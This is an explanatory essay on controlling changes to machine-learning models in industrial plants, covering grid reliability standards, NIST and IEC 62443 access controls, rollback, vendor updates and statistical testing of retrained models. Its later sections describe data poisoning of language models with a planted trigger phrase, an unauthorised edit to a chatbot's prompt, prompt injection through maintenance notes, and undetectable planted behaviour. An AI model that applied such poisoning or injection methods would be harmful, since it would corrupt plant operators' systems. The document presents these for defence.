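Many electricity companies in North America must keep a baseline. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of these standards, CIP-010, governs changes to the computer systems on which the grid depends. The version in force in December 2026, CIP-010-4, applies to systems ranked as high or medium impact.

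NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) lists five items in a baseline under the current version of the standard: the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, network ports that other machines can use to reach the system, and security patches. Companies must authorise and document changes to these items and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, they must also check for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones.

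None of the five items names a trained model, and the parts of a learned component fit them unevenly:

| Part | Nearest baseline item | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data-preparation scripts | Custom software | Good, since NERC's examples include locally developed scripts |
| Machine-learning libraries | Commercial or open-source software | Good, if the company installed them deliberately |
| Parameters | Custom software | Arguable, since the file holds numbers that other software reads |
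| Prompt | Custom software | Weak |
| Thresholds and output limits | None | They are settings |
| Model inside a vendor's device | Firmware | Good only if the vendor delivers the model as part of the firmware |

A company that reads "custom software" narrowly could replace a model's parameters every month without changing its baseline. NERC's explanation allows a broader reading, in which any intentionally installed software that is neither commercial nor open-source could count as custom. A cautious company could list the hash of the signed manifest under custom software, so that any change to the model's files changes the baseline.

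The 35-day interval suits equipment that changes slowly. Suppose a power station installs new parameters on the first of each month in 2027 and compares its files with the baseline on 31 January and 7 March, 35 days apart. Neither check would cover the version that ran throughout February.

CIP-010-5, the next version, no longer uses the phrase "baseline configuration". FERC approved it and ten other standards in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but it also gives 26 May 2026 as the date the order took effect. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), the standards take effect at the start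 of the first quarter at least 24 months after that date, which is 1 July 2028. Companies may adopt them early, but no sooner than 1 January 2027.

NERC's drafting team made the change because companies increasingly run software on virtual machines, which can start up on any free physical computer, so a list of what is installed on each machine is less useful. The team also thought the five items were too few and expected any longer list to go out of date. The new text, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*, requires companies to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of a cyber security control, such as a firewall or a password policy, and keeps the 35-day interval.

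This makes sense for virtual machines, but it leaves models of the physical process further outside the standard. Updating the parameters of a model that estimates a turbine's temperature usually does not change the firewall or the passwords, so a company could conclude that CIP-010-5 does not require it to authorise the update. That conclusion is uncertain, because NERC gives software updates as an example of changes that may alter a control.

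Retraining is harder to classify when the model is itself a security control, such as one that detects malicious code. NERC counts configuration changes to such tools but not regular signature updates (new lists of known threats), reasoning that these do not alter how the control behaves. Retraining is routine, like a signature update, but its effect is closer to that of a reconfiguration, since the new model may let through files that the old one blocked. The effect seems the better guide, because the standard's test is whether the control's behaviour changes.

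Several of the new requirements, including the 35-day monitoring, apply only to the extent that a system can meet them, and each company decides whether it qualifies for the exception. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, which could describe a device with a built-in model. FERC approved the wording but ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception, require companies to report when they use it, and send FERC yearly figures.

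### Three kinds of audit

An auditor at the refinery might want to know whether someone authorised last month's parameters, whether the approved version is the one running, or why the model estimated 1.9 per cent butane at 02:10 on Tuesday. The model's opacity makes only the last question harder to answer.

The auditor checks the authorisation by comparing the change record with the signature and the list of people entitled to approve, and checks the running version by recalculating the hashes. Neither check requires understanding the model's weights, and both work equally well for models of any size. A plant that cannot show who authorised a change or which version is running has poor records, however complex its model is.

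CISA and its co-authors warn that it is hard to "properly audit a system" when a model's decisions are hard to understand. This applies to explaining a model's estimate, but not to checking a signature or a hash. They recommend exploring tools that make decisions easier to understand, but consider it an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial plants.

Good logs help with all three audits. The agencies' example of an audit trail records the time and the AI system's inputs and outputs. They also advise plants to log AI under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. If heat adjustments based on the estimator were logged under the operators' account, nobody could later tell whether a person or the model had caused them.

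Adding the hash of the signed manifest to each log entry would also let the auditor identify which version was running. An engineer could then load that version, feed it the logged readings and confirm that it gives 1.9 per cent. Changing one reading at a time would show which mattered most. This is only a partial explanation, because it may show that the estimate depended heavily on one temperature but not whether it should have.

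After retraining, a model may give a different output for the same input, and expert users may be unable to say why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines such cases. Suppose the column's old estimator read 0.2 points too high with one crude oil, and the operators learned to raise the butane set point by 0.2 whenever that crude came in. If the retrained version corrects this error but the operators keep making the adjustment, the product will contain 0.2 points more butane than they intend.

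Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this opacity can arise. The plant may never have kept the relevant information, the user may be unable to get it in time, or the user may find it too technical or too detailed to use. A full record of each approved version prevents the loss of information and makes it easier to find, but it does little for an operator on shift, who will not read a forty-page validation report. A note on the screen that the new version reads 0.2 points lower with that crude would probably be enough. This fits the paper's standard, which requires enough understanding to act on the difference but not a complete account of the mechanism.

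Ferrario and Hatherley argue against announcing every update because that would overload users, and propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose and to whom. Their proposal covers retraining as well as changes to alarm thresholds, data pipelines and software dependencies. They illustrate it with a medical example rather than a trial, so it is unknown how well it would work in a control room.

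### A rollback to the wrong model

CISA and its co-authors advise owners to maintain a "known good state" so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. For a machine-learning component, that state depends on the plant as well as the files.

In July, the refinery stops the column and replaces its trays, the perforated plates on which rising vapour meets falling liquid. The new trays separate the butane more thoroughly. Version 6 of the estimator, which a supervisor approved in June, had an average error of 0.08 points with the old trays. In August, the retraining job produces version 7 from the first three weeks of readings after the restart, which include few hours at high load. The supervisor approves version 7 too. When the load rises in September, laboratory results show that version 7 is off by 0.25 points, and the night-shift engineer restores version 6.

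By restoring version 6, the engineer has replaced a poor model with a worse one, even though the signature is valid, the hashes match and version 6 has good test results. One of the estimator's main inputs is a temperature several trays above the bottom of the column. With the new trays, the liquid loses more butane on its way down from that sensor, so a reading that used to correspond to 1.0 per cent butane in the bottom product now corresponds to 0.6 per cent. Version 6 still estimates 1.0 per cent, an error of 0.4 percentage points.

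Because the estimate is too high, the control system adds heat that the column does not need. This wastes energy, and the extra vapour may carry heavier liquid into the butane at the top. The estimate stays well within its limits, so the fallback controller does not take over. Switching to it by hand might not help if nobody has revised its temperature setting since the trays changed.

In June, the engineer could have defended the restoration as a replacement in kind. By September, the engineer no longer could, because the new trays had changed what the estimator had to do.

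Recording the plant conditions for each version would have exposed the mismatch. If the record for version 6 lists the old trays, the people who review the tray replacement can mark all earlier versions as unfit to restore until someone has retested them. For a quick retest, an engineer can run version 6 on last week's readings and compare its estimates with that week's laboratory results, which would reveal the 0.4-point error before it affected the heat supply. Until the refinery has a better version, it can keep version 7 and limit the load, or use the fallback controller with a temperature setting revised for the new trays.

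## Who may alter what

The night-shift engineer who restored version 6 did so alone, and nothing in the control system prevented it. Better records would have helped the engineer choose a version, but whether one person should be able to replace the column's estimator is a question of access restriction. Access restriction is harder to design here than for a conventional controller because the column has eight kinds of alterable part and a program, the retraining job, makes most of the alterations.

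### Restrictions, least privilege and dual authorisation

Control CM-5 in NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires an organisation to "define, document, approve, and enforce physical and logical access restrictions" on changes. If a refinery lists the permitted people in a procedure and gets the list signed, but leaves the parameter folder open to every engineer, it has not enforced the restriction.

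Besides locks and passwords, NIST mentions change windows, which confine changes to set times, and external interfaces through which people make changes instead of working directly in the system. Both would suit the estimator. The refinery could allow new versions only on weekday day shifts, through a screen that lists approved versions, so nobody would need write access to the parameter folder.

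Control AC-6, least privilege, limits each user to the access that their assigned tasks require. It also covers processes acting on a user's behalf, so it applies to the retraining job. As the column is set up, the job can overwrite the live parameters of both models, but it only needs to read data and produce a file that something else can install.

AC-6(8), an optional addition to the control, covers programs that run with more privileges than the people who start them and so give those people privileges they were never granted. For example, a data scientist who has no permission to replace live parameters but can edit the retraining script could use the script to replace them if the retraining job has that permission.

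Dual authorisation, CM-5(4), is stricter because it requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to a selected component. Both must have the skill to tell whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely.

That last condition can be met even for a model that nobody can read, because it concerns only whether the change matches what the plant approved. Two people can establish that for a parameter file of any size by comparing hashes. Judging whether the version deserved approval is much harder. A second signature adds little to that judgment if both people read the same test report, with its average error of 0.07 points. It adds more if one person examines the errors at each load while the other checks that the recorded plant conditions still hold.

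In their industrial edition of the catalogue, Stouffer and colleagues sort the controls into baselines for systems with a low, moderate or high potential impact:

| Control | Industrial baselines that include it |
|---|---|
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Low, moderate and high |
| CM-5(1), automated enforcement and logging | High |
| CM-5(4), dual authorisation | None |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Moderate and high |
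| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate and high |
| AC-6(8), privileges of running programs | None |

Private companies use the guide voluntarily, so a refinery can decide for itself whether to require dual authorisation. It should probably do so for only a few parts, because if every routine update needs two signatures, the second person is likely to start signing without checking.

The industrial notes also cover equipment and staffing that don't fit the controls. A locked room can make up for missing passwords on an old controller, but Stouffer and colleagues warn that it may be too coarse when people need access to different functions. Operators often stay logged on around the clock, so an approval from an operator's screen needs its own sign-in, or the log will not show who gave it. Where a plant cannot separate duties, Stouffer and colleagues suggest stronger personnel security and auditing.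 For example, a small water works with one engineer might have an engineer at a neighbouring works review its change log each week.

### The same ideas in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems that IEC develops jointly with ISA99, an American standards committee. It groups its technical requirements under seven headings, two of which are relevant here. Use control defines what authorised users and devices can do within the system, and system integrity ensures that the system and its components aren't corrupted (Control Global, *IEC 62443 and zero trust*, 2025).

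The requirements become stricter over four security levels, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers. Under use control, a level 1 system must enforce the permissions of human users. The same requirement applies to programs and devices only from level 2, so a plant could meet level 1 without restricting its retraining job. Level 3 adds a supervisor's override, which suspends the normal permissions for a limited time. Level 4 adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process.

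A plant can get it without adopting level 4 throughout. According to IEC, each zone (a group of equipment with similar risks) has a separate level for each of the seven headings. The refinery could set use control at level 4 and confidentiality at level 1 for the zone that contains the estimator.

The software may not support dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, the conformity table for a Siemens SCADA product, marks both supervisor override and dual approval "Fail", although the product enforces ordinary permissions. IEC allows compensating measures, so a plant with such software could require dual approval on the server that releases new model versions. The component requirement may also change, since ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment, lists a modification to authorisation enforcement.

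Under system integrity, the control system must detect, record, report and protect against unauthorised changes to software and information. "Information" is broad enough to cover parameters and thresholds, which fitted badly into the electricity industry's baseline. But the requirement covers only unauthorised changes, so it would not apply to a poor model version installed by a job that had permission to install it.

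### Separate identities for programs

In its January outline for predictive models, NIST drafted guidance for AC-6 that deals with the job more directly. It advises organisations to consider giving training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run a model on live data) and monitoring agents their own identities, which they do not share. It also has organisations restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. At the column, that might mean:

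| Identity | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining job | A fixed copy of the training data; preparation scripts | Candidate versions, in a holding area |
| Estimator service | The approved version; live readings | The butane estimate |
| Monitoring agent | Estimates; laboratory results | Alerts and its own log |

If all three programs used one account, a mistake in the monitoring script could overwrite the live parameters, and the log would not show which program had done it. The retraining job could also edit the error records that people use to evaluate its results.

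NIST expects the permissions to change over a model's life. A data scientist may need to replace the estimator every day while the refinery commissions it, but not once it controls the heat supply, so someone has to remember to withdraw the permission. The draft text is advice within the control's discussion. The outline has no AI text yet for CM-5, the control that deals specifically with changes.

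### The key switch and the 2017 attack

Many programmable controllers, including safety controllers, have a key switch on the front. The controller accepts new logic over the network when the switch is in the program position, but in the run position it executes its existing logic and rejects replacements. The switch is valuable because a remote intruder cannot turn it, even with every password in the plant.

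Stouffer and colleagues accept either the run or the remote position for the key switch, and they advise removing the key and managing it appropriately. The run position is safer because, on some makes, the remote position lets engineering software change the mode, and an intruder may control that software.

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware now known as TRITON. The controllers had key switches, but someone had left them in the program position, so the attackers could load their own code over the network. Nobody was hurt, and the intrusion was discovered after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down.

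The plant had the right restriction, a key switch, but had left it open. A written procedure about the key would not have revealed this. An alarm on the switch position would have, and many controllers can report that position to the operators' screens. TRITON is one incident and involved no machine learning, but it points to a problem for models that change often. The logic in a safety controller may stay the same for years, so the key can stay in a drawer. The column's estimator changes every month, and staff who must open a switch that often will be tempted to leave it open.

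The refinery could have the server accept a new version for one hour after an approval and then close automatically, so that access doesn't stay open if someone forgets to close it. A physical switch can also leave learned components exposed, because on many controllers it blocks new logic but not changes to values that the logic lets other machines write. If the fault detector's alarm threshold is one of those values, someone can raise it from 0.80 to 0.90 even while the switch's key is locked in a safe.

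### Roles at the distillation column

So far, one supervisor at the refinery has approved each new version, and no rule has limited who else may alter the files. The arrangement below is stricter. "Install" means putting an approved change into service.

| Part | Operator | Process engineer | Data scientist | Vendor | Retraining job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Install | Approve | Propose | Propose | Propose |
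| Data preparation | Install | Approve | Propose | None | None |
| Software libraries | Install | Approve | Propose | Propose | None |
| Alarm threshold | Propose | One approves, another installs | Propose | None | None |
| Output limits | Install | Two approve | Propose | None | None |
| Prompt | Propose | Approve | Install | Propose | None |
| Training data | None | Approve | Propose, install | None | Read only |
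| Retraining job's settings | None | One approves, another installs | Propose | None | None |

The process engineer, who knows which loads and feeds matter to the refinery, approves new parameters. The data scientist may not approve them, because someone who has spent a month on a model tends to want it in service. The operator installs them, because he or she can see whether the column is steady enough for the change and will then know that the estimates come from a new version. The same people approve and install preparation scripts and libraries, because the refinery releases these with the parameters as one signed version.

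Operators hear every nuisance alarm, so they are good judges of when an alarm threshold needs attention. But a night with many nuisance alarms also gives them a reason to raise the threshold too far, so a process engineer enters the new value.

Dual authorisation is there to protect the output limits, which stop a wildly wrong estimate from controlling the heat supply. A data scientist whose model keeps triggering the fallback controller has an incentive to widen these limits. Requiring two engineers to approve each change adds little work, because the limits should rarely change.

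The assistant runs on the business network, where process engineers do not need an administrator's account, so a data scientist installs each new prompt after an engineer has read it. The data scientist also selects the periods of training data and corrects obvious errors. An engineer approves the selection because an engineer is more likely to notice a gap, such as missing winter months.

The retraining job's settings are subject to the same controls as the threshold because whoever installs the script decides what the job does with its permissions, which is the problem behind AC-6(8). The job has no access to its settings or its acceptance test. Letting a program approve its own updates requires separate safeguards.

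The vendor installs none of the items in this table. No one needs approval to switch to the fallback controller, which an operator must be able to do at once. Restoring an earlier version is less urgent, because the fallback controller can run the column in the meantime if its settings are current. An on-call engineer could approve by telephone the restoration of any version on a list of those still fit for use. Version 6 would have come off that list when the refinery changed the trays.

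People who manage permissions should not also manage logs, because an administrator who did both could grant a permission, use it and delete the evidence. NIST includes this separation in AC-5.

### Access through the data

The table is misleading about the training data because it shows only who may select the data, and far more people affect its contents. Laboratory staff enter the butane results that serve as labels, the correct answers from which the estimator learns. Technicians calibrate the sensors, and an administrator decides how the historian averages old readings. All of them can change the next version of the model through the data, although none has permission to alter the model itself.

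Suppose the laboratory's analyser develops a fault and reads 0.2 percentage points too high. The job trains on the latest three months of laboratory results, with about the same number from each month. After one month, a third of the labels are wrong, and the next estimator reads roughly 0.07 points too high. The error grows to about 0.13 points after two months and the full 0.2 after three. By then, every result in the window has the same error, including those the refinery uses for testing, so the new version appears accurate. The engineer approves it, and the column uses more heat than it needs.

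An attacker could do the same kind of damage deliberately, which security researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden flaw, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, this was about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The flaw was minor and made the models produce nonsense in response to a particular phrase. A soft sensor trained on numbers is a very different model, so the figure doesn't apply to the column, but it is a reason to test how much bad data a model can tolerate before assuming that a small share is harmless.

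Anyone who can falsify the historian can already mislead the operators, but training a model on its data adds a further risk. A false reading on a screen does harm only while it is displayed, and an operator may notice that it disagrees with other instruments. If the false record is also used for training, it goes on affecting the model after someone has repaired the analyser, until it drops out of the training window or someone removes it and retrains the model. Both problems call for tighter control of the same database.

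Least privilege can help with part of this. Few people need to edit old readings in the historian, and the refinery can block everyone else from doing so. It can also run the training job on a fixed copy of the data, so that nobody can alter the records between the engineer's approval and the training run. But the laboratory must be able to enter results, and permissions can't distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. In its draft text on system monitoring, NIST calls for tools that track all interactions with a model's datasets and identify poisoning attempts. Among further controls to consider, it lists restricting inputs to trusted sources and recording where components came from, but it has not yet written AI-specific text for either.

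Dividing duties over the data would help more at the column. The refinery could send one sample in ten to an outside laboratory, keep those results out of training, and use them to test each version against labels that did not come from its own analyser. The 0.2-point error would then show up in the first test with enough outside samples.

### The prompt

A prompt is the easiest part to alter because changing it requires no data or training run. In a case from outside industry, an unauthorised edit in May 2025 told xAI's chatbot Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. Bloomberg Law reported that xAI reversed the change after an investigation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when the chatbot briefly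 censored some sources.

Besides the new checks on employees' edits, the company said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Neither measure restricts who can change the prompts. The monitoring team can act only after a bad answer has appeared. Publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use, and an employee with direct access to the running prompt could change it without changing the public copy.

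A refinery is unlikely to publish its prompt, but it could show the current text to every shift supervisor and have a program compare it hourly with the approved version. This suits prompts because anyone can read them, unlike model parameters. A supervisor who saw "treat repeated alarms as low priority" would probably ask who added it.

Protecting the prompt does not protect the other text the assistant reads. A language model may follow an instruction in its input as if it were part of its prompt. This weakness is called prompt injection, and CISA and its co-authors list it among the security risks specific to AI. The column's assistant reads maintenance notes, so anyone who can write a note has some influence over its work orders, which is another reason to have a supervisor sign the orders.

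### Vendors and remote updates

Suppose the refinery buys its next fault detector from a vendor that offers to monitor the model and update it remotely. This is convenient because the vendor understands the model better than the refinery does. It would also let people outside the company, using accounts the refinery doesn't manage, change which faults raise an alarm.

In their research review *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) include unsafe model updates and compromised credentials among the ways a cloud service can affect a physical process. They treat cloud-updated models as safety-relevant software that needs validation, a means of rollback and an audit. They also conclude that fast, safety-critical loops usually need local control.

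CISA's joint guidance has more practical advice on connections. It favors designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving anyone standing access into it, so that the AI system does not become a permanent route for attackers. Where data must cross to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer and an audited staging area.

This works well for a vendor that only analyses data and sends back a report. An update, however, has to come in, and a one-way link blocks it. The refinery would need a separate route for new versions:

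1. The plant's network sends readings to an outside server and accepts no connections from it.
2. The vendor trains a new version on those readings and delivers the signed files to a holding area.
3. Refinery staff check the signature and test the version on their own records.
4. A process engineer approves it, and an operator installs it.

This causes delay, which matters most when an update fixes a security flaw. For urgent work, the refinery might let the vendor connect for a limited session. Where a plant cannot monitor remote access automatically, the substitutes that Stouffer and colleagues suggest include limiting access to a specified period and having the site telephone the remote party. They also expanded all three industrial baselines to include the ability to disconnect remote access, provided that using it does not disturb operations. The refinery can test this by cutting the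 vendor's connection during a drill. If the fault detector then stops working, it depends on a connection that the refinery may one day need to close.

Much of this has to go into the contract. CISA and its co-authors want plants to have control over switching AI features off, obtain explicit details of those features, and ask whether the product can run on site or without a continuous connection to the vendor. They also want plants to require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Their list omits notice of model changes, so the refinery would do well to add a clause that forbids the vendor to alter the model without the refinery's consent.

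Vendors can reasonably object to such a clause, because a vendor that maintains one version for all its customers cannot easily support a refinery that has declined the last four updates. A small refinery may also have little bargaining power. The right to switch the feature off is easier to obtain, but it is useful only if the refinery has a substitute. For the fault detector, the substitute could be conventional alarms on individual temperatures and pressures, which staff would have to maintain while the model is running.

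## Judging a changed model that cannot be read

The process engineer who approves new parameters for the column's estimator has to predict their effect. For conventional control logic, engineers can usually do this by reading the change.

Control CM-4 (impact analysis) in the SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to analyse how a change might affect security and privacy before making it. NIST's January outline for predictive models adds draft guidance for this control. It notes that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and widens the analysis to the computing platform, the machine-learning libraries and the data pipeline. The analysis should also consider the model's behaviour, but the draft gives no method for that. Under another control in the outline, organisations set their own quality metrics and are expected not to deploy a model that misses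 them, so each plant chooses its own tests.

### Comparing two programs and comparing two models

Many programmable controllers run ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram for relays. Each line, or rung, has conditions on the left and an output on the right. Suppose one rung allows steam to heat the column only while the liquid level at the bottom is above 20 per cent, and an engineer proposes to raise that limit to 25. A reviewer would work like this:

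1. Comparison software sets the two programs side by side and marks the one rung that differs.
2. The reviewer looks up that rung's output in a cross-reference list and finds two other rungs that use it. One opens the steam valve and the other sounds an alarm.
3. The reviewer checks whether anything else in the program depends on the valve or the alarm, finds nothing, and stops.

The reviewer now knows that the steam will shut off at levels between 20 and 25 per cent, where it used to stay on. The trace gives a short list of places to look, but it can miss effects that pass through the physical process rather than the program. For instance, shutting off steam lowers the pressure, which other rungs may read.

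Now suppose the estimator is a small neural network with twelve inputs and two layers of 64 units, which makes 5,057 parameters. After retraining, comparing the two files would show that nearly all of them had changed. Tracing the effect of each change would lead only to the butane estimate, which the reviewer already knew would be affected.

The size of the differences doesn't help much either. A much simpler estimator might subtract 0.100 points of butane for each degree of one temperature and add a constant. If retraining changes 0.100 to 0.101, the estimate at 110 °C falls by 0.11 points, which is more than the average error the specification allows. But if retraining also raises the constant by 0.11, the estimate at 110 °C doesn't change. An engineer can work this out for two numbers, but not for thousands that interact. In the larger network, swapping two units in the first layer along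 with their weights would change 154 numbers in the file and leave every estimate the same.

Some researchers try to certify regions of parameter values that keep a model's outputs within set limits. Without such a certificate, reviewers have to run the new version and look at what it does.

### From stored data to staged release

CISA and its co-authors advise plants to test first on infrastructure built for testing, where crude tests can be repeated quickly. Plants should then test on more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, and finally in production, where they can run the new version in parallel or release it in stages. The table shows which steps would catch each of four possible faults in a new version of the estimator.

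| Fault | Stored data | Simulation | Hardware in the loop | Parallel running | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.25 points low at high load | Yes, if the records include high load | If the simulator is accurate there | If the simulator is accurate there | Only if the load rises during the trial | Only if the load rises |
| Jumps from minute to minute, so the heat supply swings | Shows the jumps only | Yes | Yes | Shows the jumps only | Yes |
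| Arrives too late for the control system | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the timing is logged | Yes |
| Does not suit the new trays | Not with records from before the change | Only if someone updated the simulator | Only if someone updated the simulator | Yes | Yes |

Tests on stored data are the easiest to run. An engineer runs the old and new versions on a year of readings and compares both with the laboratory results, separately for each load and feed. But the old version was controlling the column when those readings were taken. The new version would have set the heat differently, which would have changed the later readings. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other machines that act on the physical world, offline tests do not directly cover this feedback.

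Simulation restores the feedback and lets engineers try upsets they would not want to cause in a real column, but its results depend on the simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. They also want the simulator to be sufficiently independent of whatever it evaluates. If the refinery trained its simulator on the same laboratory results as the estimator, a fault in the analyser would affect both, and the test would show good agreement despite the fault.

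In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller and server to a simulated column. The test lets them find estimates that arrive late, or a new library that turns a missing reading into a zero. They can also unplug the server to check that the fallback controller takes over. CISA and its co-authors add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling.

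In parallel running, the new version receives live readings and records its estimates while the approved version keeps control of the heat. This tests the new version on the column as it is today, which would have exposed version 6 after the tray change. Four weeks of parallel running produce 40,320 estimates, but if the laboratory tests three samples a day, the engineer can check only 84 of them against laboratory results. For the rest, the engineer can see where the two versions disagree but not which one is wrong.

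A software company can try an update on one per cent of its users, but the refinery has only one column, so it has to stage the release by time, load and authority. The new version might control the heat on day shifts at normal load for a week, with its estimate limited to within 0.1 points of the old version's, and take on nights and high load later. CISA and its co-authors urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI. A first week without problems is weak evidence of safety because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, an absence of recorded harm may come from limited exposure, cautious use or chance.

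Going through all five steps for every update would be slow. The survey suggests matching the effort to the change, with targeted retests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when core behaviour changes. The refinery can't know in advance which kind of change retraining will produce, so it could use the stored-data comparison to decide how many of the other steps to require.

### How many cases without a failure are enough

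Suppose a failure means an estimate that is wrong by more than 0.5 points, and the new version gets through n test cases without one. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the refinery needs about 30,000 cases with no failure. One failure would raise that number to about 47,000.

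At one estimate a minute, 30,000 estimates take 21 days, but they are not independent, because the column at 10:01 is almost the same as it was at 10:00. If conditions take about two hours to change appreciably, a day contains roughly 12 separate cases, and collecting 30,000 takes 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. The monthly job would replace the version about 80 times in that period.

Laboratory sampling sets an even tighter limit, because the refinery can recognise a failure only where it has a laboratory result. Three samples a day make 1,095 a year, so a full year without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 365 samples.

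A target of 1 in 10,000 isn't demanding, since it allows about one bad minute a week. Testing can't establish very low failure rates for a model that changes every month, so the refinery has to rely on protections that work whatever the model does, such as the output limits and the safety instrumented system.

### Updates that only look better

Even a large test can mislead if the same data are used to choose an update and to judge it. Suppose a data scientist trains twenty versions of the fault detector, scores them all on the March records and proposes the one with the highest score. Some of the twenty will have scored well by luck, so the highest score probably overstates that version's performance.

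Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an update is a false improvement, meaning that it scores higher than the current model on the data used to choose it but no higher on separate data. In a typical trial, Sunaryono fitted small classification models to 630 rows of a table and used another 1,800 rows to pick the best of 173 combinations of models and thresholds. Sunaryono then checked on data set aside from the start whether the pick was better than the current model.

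The usual rule is to accept any update with a higher score. Across five collections of datasets and nearly 10,000 decisions, 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of the updates accepted this way were false improvements. Small gains were the least reliable, with false improvements making up 38 to 64 per cent of updates that gained half a percentage point or less.

BRIDGE is a stricter rule with three steps:

1. Split the 1,800 rows into three parts. Choose a candidate on two parts and judge it on the third, rotating until each part has served once as the judge.
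2. Resample the combined results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance, and take the value that 95 per cent of the resamples exceed.
3. Accept the update only if that value is above half a percentage point.

Under this rule, at most 1.7 per cent of accepted updates in any collection were false improvements. One collection consisted of independent synthetic tasks, so the reasoning behind 3/n applies to it. In that collection, 8 of 475 accepted updates were false improvements, which gives an upper bound of 3.56 per cent. With none, the same formula would have given about 3/475, or 0.6 per cent.

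The rule also rejects good updates, keeping only 34 to 80 per cent of the worthwhile ones that the usual rule accepted. Holding back part of the data for a final check produced similarly few false improvements, though it accepted fewer updates. When Sunaryono tested the parts of the rule separately, allowing for chance (step 2) helped most in four of the five collections and tied for first in the other. A plant could probably get much of the benefit by rejecting gains small enough to be due to chance.

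The most striking result came from 12 medical tasks, such as predicting deaths in intensive care, where the share of false improvements fell from 20 per cent to none among 1,199 accepted updates. This result calls for caution because all the false improvements under the usual rule came from two health surveys, and the difference was not statistically significant when counted over the six sources of data instead of the 12 tasks (p = 0.17). The test was also a second attempt, with a different main measure, after an earlier run on the same tasks had failed a preset criterion.

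The principle applies to plants better than the numbers do. Sunaryono excluded time series and put drift outside the method's scope, but a plant's records are a time series with drift. If the refinery shuffled its minutes into three parts, 10:01 might land in one part and 10:02 in another, and the judging data would hardly be separate. It would be better to choose on January to March records and judge on April's. The published rule also handles only classification, so it could suit the fault detector but not the estimator. It treats each decision separately, whereas monthly retraining is a chain of updates to one model.

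The medical tasks also show that a real improvement in score can be unwelcome. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged per 1,000 from 98 to 386, and 197 of the additional flags were false alarms. This counted as an improvement because the scoring treated one detected case as worth four false alarms. A new fault detector that nearly quadrupled its alarms could pass a similar test, and operators might start ignoring it. The refinery should therefore decide how many false alarms a detected fault is worth before anyone scores the candidates. It should also score each load separately, as with the estimator.

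### What tests miss

The most dangerous conditions are usually the rarest in the data. Suppose the column has flooded twice in five years, meaning that liquid backed up inside it instead of flowing down. The historian holds about 2.6 million minutes of data from that period but only two floods. Even if a new version handles both correctly, the exact formula with n = 2 gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on its failure rate in floods.

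CISA and its co-authors say that safety-related edge cases are among the data that are hard to capture in industry, and that plants need their operators' expertise to capture such data. Operators at the refinery could describe the upsets they remember, including near misses that left little trace in the records, and engineers could simulate them. Engineers can also introduce faults on purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests sensor bias, wrong timestamps, delays and network loss, and recommends checking whether the system detects and contains each failure. It also recommends grouping generated cases by cause. Ten thousand simulated floods that all begin with the same blocked tray provide much less evidence than ten thousand floods with different causes.

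Deliberate tampering is worse. Cryptographers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will find. The refinery therefore has to consider who trained a purchased model as well as its test results.

### Explanation tools

Explanation tools are the nearest substitute for reading the change. CISA and its co-authors distinguish explainability, which covers the reasons for a particular decision, from transparency, which covers how the whole system works. They leave open whether explanation tools are adequate for plants. One reason to doubt it is that the tools are meant to help developers understand a model, while a plant needs information that an engineer or operator can act on.

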